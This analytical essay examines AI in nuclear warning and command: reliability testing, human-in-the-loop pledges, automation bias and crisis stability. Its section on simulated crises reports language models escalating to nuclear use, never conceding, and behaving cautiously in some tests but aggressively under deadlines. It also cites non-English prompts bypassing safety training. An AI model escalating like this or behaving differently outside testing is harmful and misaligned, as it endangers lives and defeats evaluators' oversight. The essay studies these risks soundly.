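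A single fused display would remove the direct sensor data that helped to expose NORAD's false numbers in June 1980. After that alarm, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the NORAD display with the direct sensor display, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* considers what would have happened if a sophisticated algorithm, instead of a faulty counter, had produced the display. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the doubt, because NORAD might not have known how the algorithm reached its assessment. A fused picture with consistent tracks and plausible targets would also be harder to distrust than the random twos that appeared in 1980.

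Designers can keep most of the benefit of fusion and lose less independence if different teams build a separate model for each sensor, using different training data, and operators can see each model's output beside the raw data. The fused picture would then supplement the separate outputs instead of replacing them. NORAD set a precedent in 1980, when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software from the one that had failed.

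Separate models cost more, and they will sometimes disagree about a real attack. Requiring every sensor to agree would add false negatives, as in the search for launchers among decoys. An enemy could also destroy the radars first, leaving only the satellites. Operators would then have to decide whether to trust the satellites alone, with less time left than if they had trusted them from the start.

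## Whether reliability can be shown without a nuclear war

Suppose one warning system raises a false alarm every 25,000 years on average, and another raises one every 100 years. Over ten years, the first has a 99.96 percent chance of raising no false alarms and the second has a 90 percent chance. Their owners would probably see no difference between them, although the first is 250 times as reliable.

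A government can act on an AI system's reliability only if it knows how reliable the system is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treat building a very reliable system and demonstrating its reliability as separate problems, and think engineers fall short more often on the second. Loss and Johnson saw this difficulty in a disarming strike, where the attacker has no real-world experience to validate its AI against. This argument does not depend on how good AI becomes, because even an attacker with a near-perfect search would need reason to trust it.

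### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen a perfect record want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 percent upper bound, which satisfies:

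(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A hundred faultless trials, for example, show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent.

In the earlier example of a strike on 100 launchers, the attacker needed a 99.95 percent success rate against each, or one failure in 2,000. Showing this would take about 6,000 faultless trials under realistic conditions, or about 9,500 trials if one failed. The attacker could instead rehearse the whole strike, and 59 faultless rehearsals against 100 launchers each would be enough. Varied rehearsals would be the better test, because 6,000 trials against launchers with the same camouflage are not really independent. They would show that the search defeats that camouflage, but very little about whether it defeats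 others.

The false alarm requirement is much harder to test. The earlier warning example required false alarms to be 25,000 years apart on average, and showing that would take about 75,000 years without a false alarm.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a system has run without failure for a time t should give it an even chance of doing so for another t. The chance that it runs without failure for a further time s is t / (t + s). After ten years without failure, its chance of lasting another 25,000 years is about 0.04 percent.

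*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the same point about software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. Extra copies would help less in testing a warning system, because they would all receive the same satellite and radar data and so make the same mistakes at the same time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

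Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the system's estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first, and the remaining faults can cause errors extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

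A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to run the corrected program for a long time before they can trust it. This is a problem for AI because retraining can change a network's outputs for inputs unrelated to the fault. A military that retrained its warning software every year would never have more than a year's operating experience with any version.

### What simulation and other substitutes can establish

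Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely act and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing 1.14 million years of operation would take 16 days. Nuclear tasks could fit this description. A computer that simulates a year of sensor data in a minute would cover 75,000 years in 52 days.

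Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought the doubt had moved to the software that feeds in the test cases and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right. A simulation shows how a system handles the situations the simulation's designers thought of, so it supports a claim about the real world only if they left out nothing important. If they leave out a reflection that occurs once a century and triggers a false alarm, the system can pass all 75,000 simulated years and still raise false alarms 250 times too often. Without other evidence, designers who are 90 percent sure that they left out nothing important should be at most about 90 percent confident in the result, however long the simulation runs.

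Recorded sensor data contain real events that nobody would have thought to simulate. But if a state had kept 60 years of data and its AI processed all of it without a false alarm, this would show only that the false alarm rate is below about one in 20 years. Even that result holds only if the future resembles the archive and the AI did not train on the same recordings.

Replay works much better for common events. The Space Force's filter for false missile tracks discarded no real event in a study of more than 100,000 tracks. If, for illustration, 10,000 of those tracks were real, the filter probably discards fewer than 3 in 10,000 real events. But no archive contains a nuclear missile attack, so replay cannot directly measure how well a system would detect one.

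In an exercise, a state can hide its own launchers and send its own forces to find them. This tests the sensors and radio links together in real weather, which a simulation does poorly. Sixty exercises with 100 launchers each would provide the 6,000 trials, but the result would apply to an adversary only if it hid its launchers in much the same way.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, is better at exposing weaknesses than at showing reliability. The Marines who somersaulted past DARPA's detector proved in one test that it had a serious weakness. Catching them all would have proved little, because the rule of three applies only to trials that represent normal use, and a red team picks its tricks. A red team's failure to find a weakness is reassuring only if the team knows as much as the enemy and is at least as inventive.

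Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. Unlike testing, it can rule out a kind of error completely. Engineers might prove, for instance, that warning software never sends an attack message unless both satellites and radars have reported missiles. But the proof would hold only if the hardware worked as described, so it would not have prevented the false alarms of June 1980, which came from a faulty circuit.

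Proofs are also of limited use for image recognition, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a launcher looks like. They work better for the simpler software around a classifier, but Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that even this is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

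A state could also run an AI beside its existing warning system for years, without letting it raise alarms, and compare the two. This would test the AI on live data, but ten faultless years would only show that it gives false alarms less often than about once every three years. Relying on this result also means assuming that the AI will perform as well in a crisis as it did in quiet years.

A rule that leaders act only when two systems both report an attack relies on the systems making mistakes independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed an average of 7 times in 10,000, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 2 million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions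 had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another. A long trial may not reveal the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are hundreds of times more frequent than they would be if the failures were independent, yet testers would probably see none in 100 years.

A safety case is a structured argument, based on the available evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked software contractors for safety cases. Reviewers can see and challenge each assumption, an advantage over a test score alone. But the argument depends on its pieces of evidence not sharing a flaw. If the same simulation was used to train the AI, test it and guide the red team, all three pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption.

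Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining good evidence will raise confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude that ultra-high reliability needs. For example, if a developer's last ten systems all met their requirements, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92 percent. They don't set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone will pay for.

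### Capable but unreliable AI

AI systems can now do some very difficult tasks while still failing at many easier ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks and measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes. It reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of 27 minutes or less, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

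Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, did much better at both levels. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives its 50 percent figure as 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 percent figure as about 4 hours. The two models' results are not strictly comparable, because METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 between the two measurements.

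METR fits a curve to each model's results. If H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, its odds of success on a task of length L are (H/L)^b, where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The figures above imply a b of about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 1 for Mythos Preview. Extending the curves to higher success rates gives:

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
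|---|---|---|
| 50% (METR's estimate) | 4 h 49 min | 16 h |
| 80% (METR's estimate) | 27 min | 4 h |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.95% (extrapolated) | 0.04 seconds | 29 seconds |

The table illustrates how much more a requirement of 99.95 percent demands than one of 80 percent, but its extrapolated rows are not forecasts. Marcus points out that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than its 2-minute ones, so the simple curve is wrong in the range that contains the 27-minute result. Even the 50 percent figures become uncertain when a model can do nearly every task in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

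It also counts against a pessimistic reading of Loss and Johnson. The 80 percent figure rose about ninefold between the two models, while the 50 percent figure rose a little more than threefold. So reliability is improving, perhaps faster than capability, though from a level far below what a disarming strike needs.

Results from ordinary work are lower. Naam estimates that AI reaches an 80 percent success rate on real research tasks only if they take about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.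 An average success rate would therefore be a poor guide to how well such a system would do a new kind of task.

METR tests language models on software work, so its scores do not measure how well a classifier finds launchers. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that software scores every answer and that very few of the tasks punish mistakes. Both features also make METR's tests easier than nuclear tasks.

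Automatic scoring matters because developers also use it in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them, as it can check whether a program runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports new results that include tasks requiring more judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A computer cannot check a judgment that an adversary is preparing to attack until the attack comes or the crisis ends, and even a peaceful ending may not show whether the judgment was right.

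### Comparison with existing systems and officers

Nobody has ever proved that the existing warning systems and the officers who run them meet these standards. In the four threat assessment conferences described earlier, American officers correctly decided each time that no attack was under way. That record is consistent with an error rate as high as 53 percent (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for so few trials). More than 60 years have passed without a nuclear launch in response to a false warning, which shows only that such launches probably happen less than once every 20 years on average.

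Requiring 75,000 faultless years from AI but not from humans would therefore be a double standard. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. McDonnell and colleagues also think AI could reduce human error in nuclear forces.

Showing that an AI is no worse than the system it replaces takes far less evidence. If the present system raises a serious false alarm every ten years, 30 years without one from the AI would be enough. Analysts can also run both systems on the same data and study the cases where they disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the AI would be right in five out of five only about 3 percent of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes. Analysts might collect five disagreements over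 minor false alarms in a day, but collecting five over serious ones could take 50 years.

Testing the AI on old recordings could speed this up, but would make it look more reliable than it is, because its designers know about the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 and will make sure it handles them correctly. Officers have also had decades to learn the present system's weaknesses and can allow for many of them. They would have to start again with a new system, which might have a lower average error rate but would make unfamiliar mistakes.

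Littlewood and Strigini observe that replacing an alarm system changes several things at once, including the balance between false and missed alarms, the display, and the training operators need. The effect on overall risk is easy to predict only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one, but then there may be little reason to buy it.

The comparison with existing systems also doesn't help an attacker considering a disarming strike if its AI would still miss some launchers, even when it finds them better than human analysts do.

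For early warning, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the overall system so that it does not need ultra-reliable software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safety mechanism. A government could set a similar limit on its trust in an AI warning system and ensure that a false warning from it could not lead to a launch unless something else also failed.

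## Whether human control makes up for unreliable AI

Governments that have addressed the problem mostly accept that AI may collect, sort and summarise information in a nuclear crisis, as long as a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This last safeguard works only if that person notices when the AI is wrong and has the time, information and authority to overrule it.

### What governments have promised

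In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a "human in the loop" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that no other recognised nuclear power had made this official policy before. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

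The American promise is broader than the joint Biden–Xi statement because it also covers actions that inform a decision, including warning and intelligence. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so a state could let software assemble its entire picture of an attack and still comply with it.

The American wording doesn't specify which actions are "critical". The Space Force's new software, for example, filters out false missile tracks before operators see them. One official could call this critical to informing the president, because a track that the filter wrongly discards will never reach him. Another could call it routine data cleaning. The wording also doesn't specify what the human must do. An officer counts as in the loop whether he studies the raw data for ten minutes or presses "confirm" after reading a one-line summary.

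A later administration can rewrite a posture review, but Congress has given the principle of human control some legal backing. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Someone still has to turn that phrase into procedures for particular systems.

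The Biden–Xi statement is a sentence that both governments put in their separate accounts of a meeting. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but he counts it as a success by the standards of arms control with China. Neither government can check whether the other is following it, because both keep their military uses of AI secret. In the Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, complains that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definitions and no means of holding anyone to account.

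Horowitz names the United States, Britain, France and China as examples of states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His examples do not include Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, or India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

None of these promises would keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Chris McGuire, who suggested the American commitment while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that people who read it that way are "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to benefit early warning greatly. If he is right, whoever makes the final decision will depend on machines for much of what they know.

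### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine has not raised an alarm. Some staff at Central Command made the second mistake in 2026 when they assumed that the Maven targeting software would flag outdated intelligence. People can also reject correct advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

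People have died both because operators failed to correct a machine's error and because they overruled a machine that was right. In 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of failures by machines and people. The Patriot's automated systems made the first error by misidentifying the aircraft, and the crews' established practice was to leave the automated settings on. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

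Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using a few features such as the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

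People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, but learn its limits as they gain more.

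Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin, so they had good reason to take advice.

The 2026 study measured mistakes directly. Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9 percent. Those are percentages of all the easier rounds, including ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets, after allowing for differences in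 skill at the task, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

These results count against the idea that soldiers will simply do what a computer tells them. They also suggest that training helps, but they don't prove it, because West Point selects its students, more than half of the cadets invited did not take part, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds in the calculation is about what one would expect if it included rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch.

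An officer watching for a nuclear attack would face a harder test than the cadets did. The cadets answered before they saw the AI's answer, so they had a judgment of their own to defend. A warning officer may see the machine's assessment first and never form a separate one. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, while a good warning system might go for years without a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm.

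If a machine makes an error with probability e, and a person catches a share c of its errors, the chance of an uncaught error is e(1 − c). Suppose, for illustration, that a machine is wrong once in 1,000 reports and its operator catches 90 percent of the errors, so that one report in 10,000 contains an uncaught error. A better machine is wrong only once in 10,000 reports, but its operator has come to trust it and catches only half of the errors, which leaves one uncaught error in 20,000 reports. Cutting the machine's error rate by a factor of ten has therefore only halved the rate of uncaught errors. Someone who assumed that the operator still caught 90 percent would expect one in 100,000.

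The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests are good, but in the experiment the description gave no information about accuracy, because the researchers chose the right and wrong answers at random. Officers who learn to trust well-tested systems would have the same problem with a nuclear warning system whose tests could not show how it would perform in a real attack.

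### Time, filtered reports and a single option

A warning officer or president may have full legal authority over a decision but little opportunity to exercise it. If checking one report against its source takes two minutes, a person can check ten reports in 20 minutes but only three in six minutes, however quickly software produces them.

AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave leaders even less time, because sensors would detect them later. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slower, deliberate thought. Time pressure pushes people towards intuitive judgment, but catching a machine's mistake usually takes deliberate thought. Horowitz adds that detecting a launch earlier could leave more time for deliberation.

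Filtering by software can mislead a careful person even when there is plenty of time. Suppose an intelligence agency has 12 reports about an adversary's missile forces, eight suggesting an exercise and four suggesting preparations for an attack. Each report is twice as likely to appear in the situation it suggests as in the other, the reports are independent, and the president initially thinks an exercise and an attack equally likely. Together, the 12 reports make an exercise 16 times as likely as an attack (2^8 / 2^4 = 16). If software ranks the reports by how threatening they are and the president sees only the top four, an attack seems 16 times as likely as an exercise. All four reports are accurate, so the president could not find the error by checking them and would have to know how the software chose them.

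Human staff also filter reports, and anxious staff might choose the same four. But a president can ask an aide what was in the others, and several aides may disagree in front of him. If every agency uses the same software, that disagreement may disappear.

When AI recommends a single option, the president's task changes from finding a response to deciding whether there is a good reason to reject one. A list of several options can also have gaps. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated lists that leave out creative solutions. According to AI Frontiers, leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. Software that proposes a response within seconds would often supply the first idea.

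Designers can reduce these dangers. An officer could record an assessment before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did. A summary could include the strongest evidence against its conclusion and the number of reports it leaves out. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users question a system's output and check it independently. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The Pentagon now asks that some threat-assessment software explain its reasoning, but this does not necessarily make the software easier to supervise. Independent checking also takes time, so it works better for judgments that officials make in the days before a possible attack than for those they make in the last minutes.

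### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The advice itself could also be dangerous. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can propose responses to a crisis, and researchers have tested these proposals in war games.

An early study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared language models with human experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. They agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's decision or had the model write out a discussion among the team's members. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. Those models are now several generations old, but later work has also found that the wording and framing of a task affect a model's choices.

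In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two fictional nuclear superpowers. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders against each other and copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

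In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. This figure counts games, not decisions or individual players, although AI Frontiers describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices.

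The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Kimball worries about the lists of options that AI might prepare for a president. A model that never makes concessions itself may also leave them off such a list, though Payne did not test that.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that the model's training, which rewards answers that people judge harmless, gave it a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

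There are good reasons to doubt that these results predict the advice a real government would get. The models played leaders trying to win rather than advisers trying to keep a leader out of trouble. In some scenarios, they were told that an opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games, so Payne cannot show that people would have been more restrained under his rules. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and 21 games is a small sample for seven scenarios and three models. Newer models may also behave differently.

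The effect of deadlines is more useful evidence than the 95 percent figure. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The finding is somewhat uncertain because the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. But it shows how a model can pass one set of tests and behave very differently in conditions that resemble a nuclear crisis more closely.

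Language may be another such condition. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English. It cites earlier findings that a model's value judgments can differ between languages and that prompts in other languages can bypass its safety training. It also asks whether cultural associations in some languages could instead strengthen restraint. If so, the same model might give American and Japanese officials different advice about the same crisis.

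A more direct test would put experienced officials through a simulated crisis, give a randomly chosen half of them a model's advice, and compare the two groups' decisions. It could show whether officials resist aggressive advice, whether they notice options the advice omits, and whether a cautious model makes them more cautious. Testing models against each other cannot answer these questions because it leaves out the person who is supposed to be the safeguard.

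### Whether leaders would defer to a machine

AI Frontiers argues that the concern about machines deciding on nuclear war is misplaced. Political leaders have great confidence in their own judgment. An American president would not let AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so he would hardly let it decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A president who proposed it would face public outrage, as only 3 percent of Americans think one should trust information from AI almost all of the time. Authoritarian rulers are even less likely to give up control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 published requests by the Chinese military for AI projects found none for making nuclear decisions.

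Horowitz adds that militaries have their own reasons for caution. They want weapons that work, test them strictly, and dislike losing control of the most destructive ones. Leaders also want to keep their options open in a crisis, which automatic decisions would prevent.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a nuclear power will casually hand the decision to a computer. The Chinese procurement study is weaker support for it than it seems, because a military would probably not advertise its most sensitive nuclear projects. Leaders who fear that an enemy will kill them before they can respond may be more willing to automate the decision.

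The argument for human control does not cover a leader who makes the decision himself but relies on information that a machine has assembled. Even a president who would never ask AI whether to launch will ask how many missiles are coming. When William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski with the false report of 2,200 Soviet missiles, Brzezinski was listening to a trusted colleague and would not have thought he was deferring to a computer, but the number came from a computer error. Future warnings could reach a president the same way, with AI involved several steps earlier and nobody in the room aware of it.

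AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It warns that AI is making war more likely by distorting what leaders believe, and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and helped spread them online. It therefore differs from those who worry about human control mainly over launch authority, and both sides have reason to ask where a leader's information comes from.

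### Which nuclear tasks can tolerate mistakes

If human supervision works well for only some tasks, a single rule about AI in nuclear forces will be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. In his 2025 article on AI and nuclear weapons, Herbert Lin argues for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each use separately.

The earlier formula for errors that get past a supervisor can be extended to show why the answers differ. If H is the harm done by an uncaught error, the expected harm each time someone uses the system is:

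e × (1 − c) × H

Suppose that AI is wrong once in 100 uses and people catch 90 percent of its errors. If it inspects missile parts and each uncaught error costs $1 million, the expected cost is $1,000 per inspection, and AI may well save more than that. If it advises on whether to launch and each uncaught error starts a war that kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 each time a leader asks for advice, even though the software and the supervision are just as good. A fair comparison would subtract the harm people cause without AI, but no plausible saving of time or money could justify the second use unless AI also made a mistaken launch less likely.

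The table ranks six tasks, roughly from the most tolerant of error to the least.

| Task | What an error could do | Time to catch it | Public evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A part fails, or crews replace a good one | Days to months | Militaries use AI to predict when equipment will need repair |
| Cybersecurity | An intruder goes unnoticed, or software blocks a genuine user | Seconds to months | The United States is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity |
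| Planning | A plan contains a wrong target or lacks a useful option | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | American forces used AI to plan conventional strikes on Iran |
| Intelligence | Analysts misjudge an adversary's forces or intentions | Months in peacetime, hours in a crisis | American forces used AI to analyse intelligence in the Iran war |
| Warning | Leaders see a false attack or miss a real one | Minutes | The Space Force has developed a filter for false missile tracks |
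| Launch advice | A leader starts a nuclear war by mistake | Minutes at most | None |

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said it was mainly interested in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though it was still working on nuclear systems, in areas such as cybersecurity. Kimball instead describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control as well as conventional forces. Scharre and Depp are more specific about the United States, and the known American projects fit their account better. There is little public evidence about Russia or China.

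The ranking depends partly on how much a system may do without human approval. Cybersecurity software that alerts a technician to a possible intruder can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. Software that automatically disconnects a suspicious link could cut off a command post during a crisis, and officers there might take the silence for the start of an attack. Planning errors are also much less dangerous when staff have months to review a plan than when a president needs a new one within minutes.

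Errors can also pass from a task that tolerates them to one that doesn't. The mistake about the Minab school passed from an intelligence file to a target list and then led to a strike. A misreading of routine movements by nuclear launchers might do little harm in a weekly intelligence report, but if a warning system relied on it, it could help convince a president that a false alarm is real. A government that weighs each use separately therefore also has to trace where each system's output goes and judge the system by the most sensitive decision that depends on it.

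Kimball proposes that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could prevent software from sending a launch order by itself, but a president could still send one because of a false report, so the systems that supply those reports also need independent checks.

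## Effects on stability between nuclear powers

Even if AI never finds every hidden launcher, it could change what governments do in a crisis. Loss and Johnson argued that a leader might judge a slightly better counterforce capability good enough to use. They also argued that states with small arsenals would doubt any promise by rivals not to use AI against their weapons, so these states might loosen their own safeguards to make sure they could retaliate. Loss and Johnson expected future instability to come less from AI itself than from the old difficulty of making threats and assurances believable.

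### When an imperfect strike seems worthwhile

Whether a strike seems good enough depends partly on how likely the leader thinks an enemy attack is. A simple model illustrates this, with numbers that do not describe any real country. A leader who cares only about damage to their own country must choose between striking first and waiting. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack, D2 the damage if the other side strikes first, and D1 the damage from retaliation after the leader's own strike. Waiting costs q × D2 on average and striking costs D1, so the leader prefers to strike when:

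q × D2 > D1

If D2 is 100 and D1 is 10, the leader prefers to strike once q passes 10 percent. If AI halves D1 to 5, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

AI can halve D1 without being near-perfect. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, suppose each launcher that fires does one unit of damage. Raising the chance of destroying each one from 90 to 95 percent cuts the average number left to retaliate from 10 to 5, although the strike would still almost never destroy them all. With that improvement, a leader who thought an attack 7 percent likely would strike instead of waiting.

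The same leader might strike even if the AI did not work, because the choice depends on what the leader believes about D1. If the leader expects 5 units of retaliation and the true figure is still 10, striking seems to reduce the average damage from 7 to 5 but actually raises it to 10.

The model also connects AI's use in warning with its use in finding launchers. A doubtful warning that raised the leader's estimate of an attack from 1 to 7 percent would change the decision only after the search had improved. A state that gets better at finding its rival's launchers therefore has more to fear from its own false alarms. The rival can work this out too, and if it concludes that an attack has become more likely, its own q rises. That in turn gives the first state more reason to fear an attack.

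Real thresholds are probably much higher than these, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. It ignores the people a strike would kill in the other country, and it assumes that the leader knows all three numbers. It also treats a certain war and a possible war as equally bad if their average damage is the same. A leader who waits when q is 7 percent has a 93 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war altogether, and most leaders would give that chance far more weight than the model does.

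### A brief window, or the fear of one

A careful attacker could wait for the kind of brief window Kallenborn described, when it knew where all the enemy's weapons were. But it would also need enough weapons within range at that moment, and the opportunity might come in peacetime, when it had no wish to attack.

Kallenborn thinks the mere possibility is destabilising, because in a crisis neither government would know whether its forces were exposed. If the United States dispersed its bombers to protect them, Russian officials would have to guess whether the Americans feared an attack or were preparing one.

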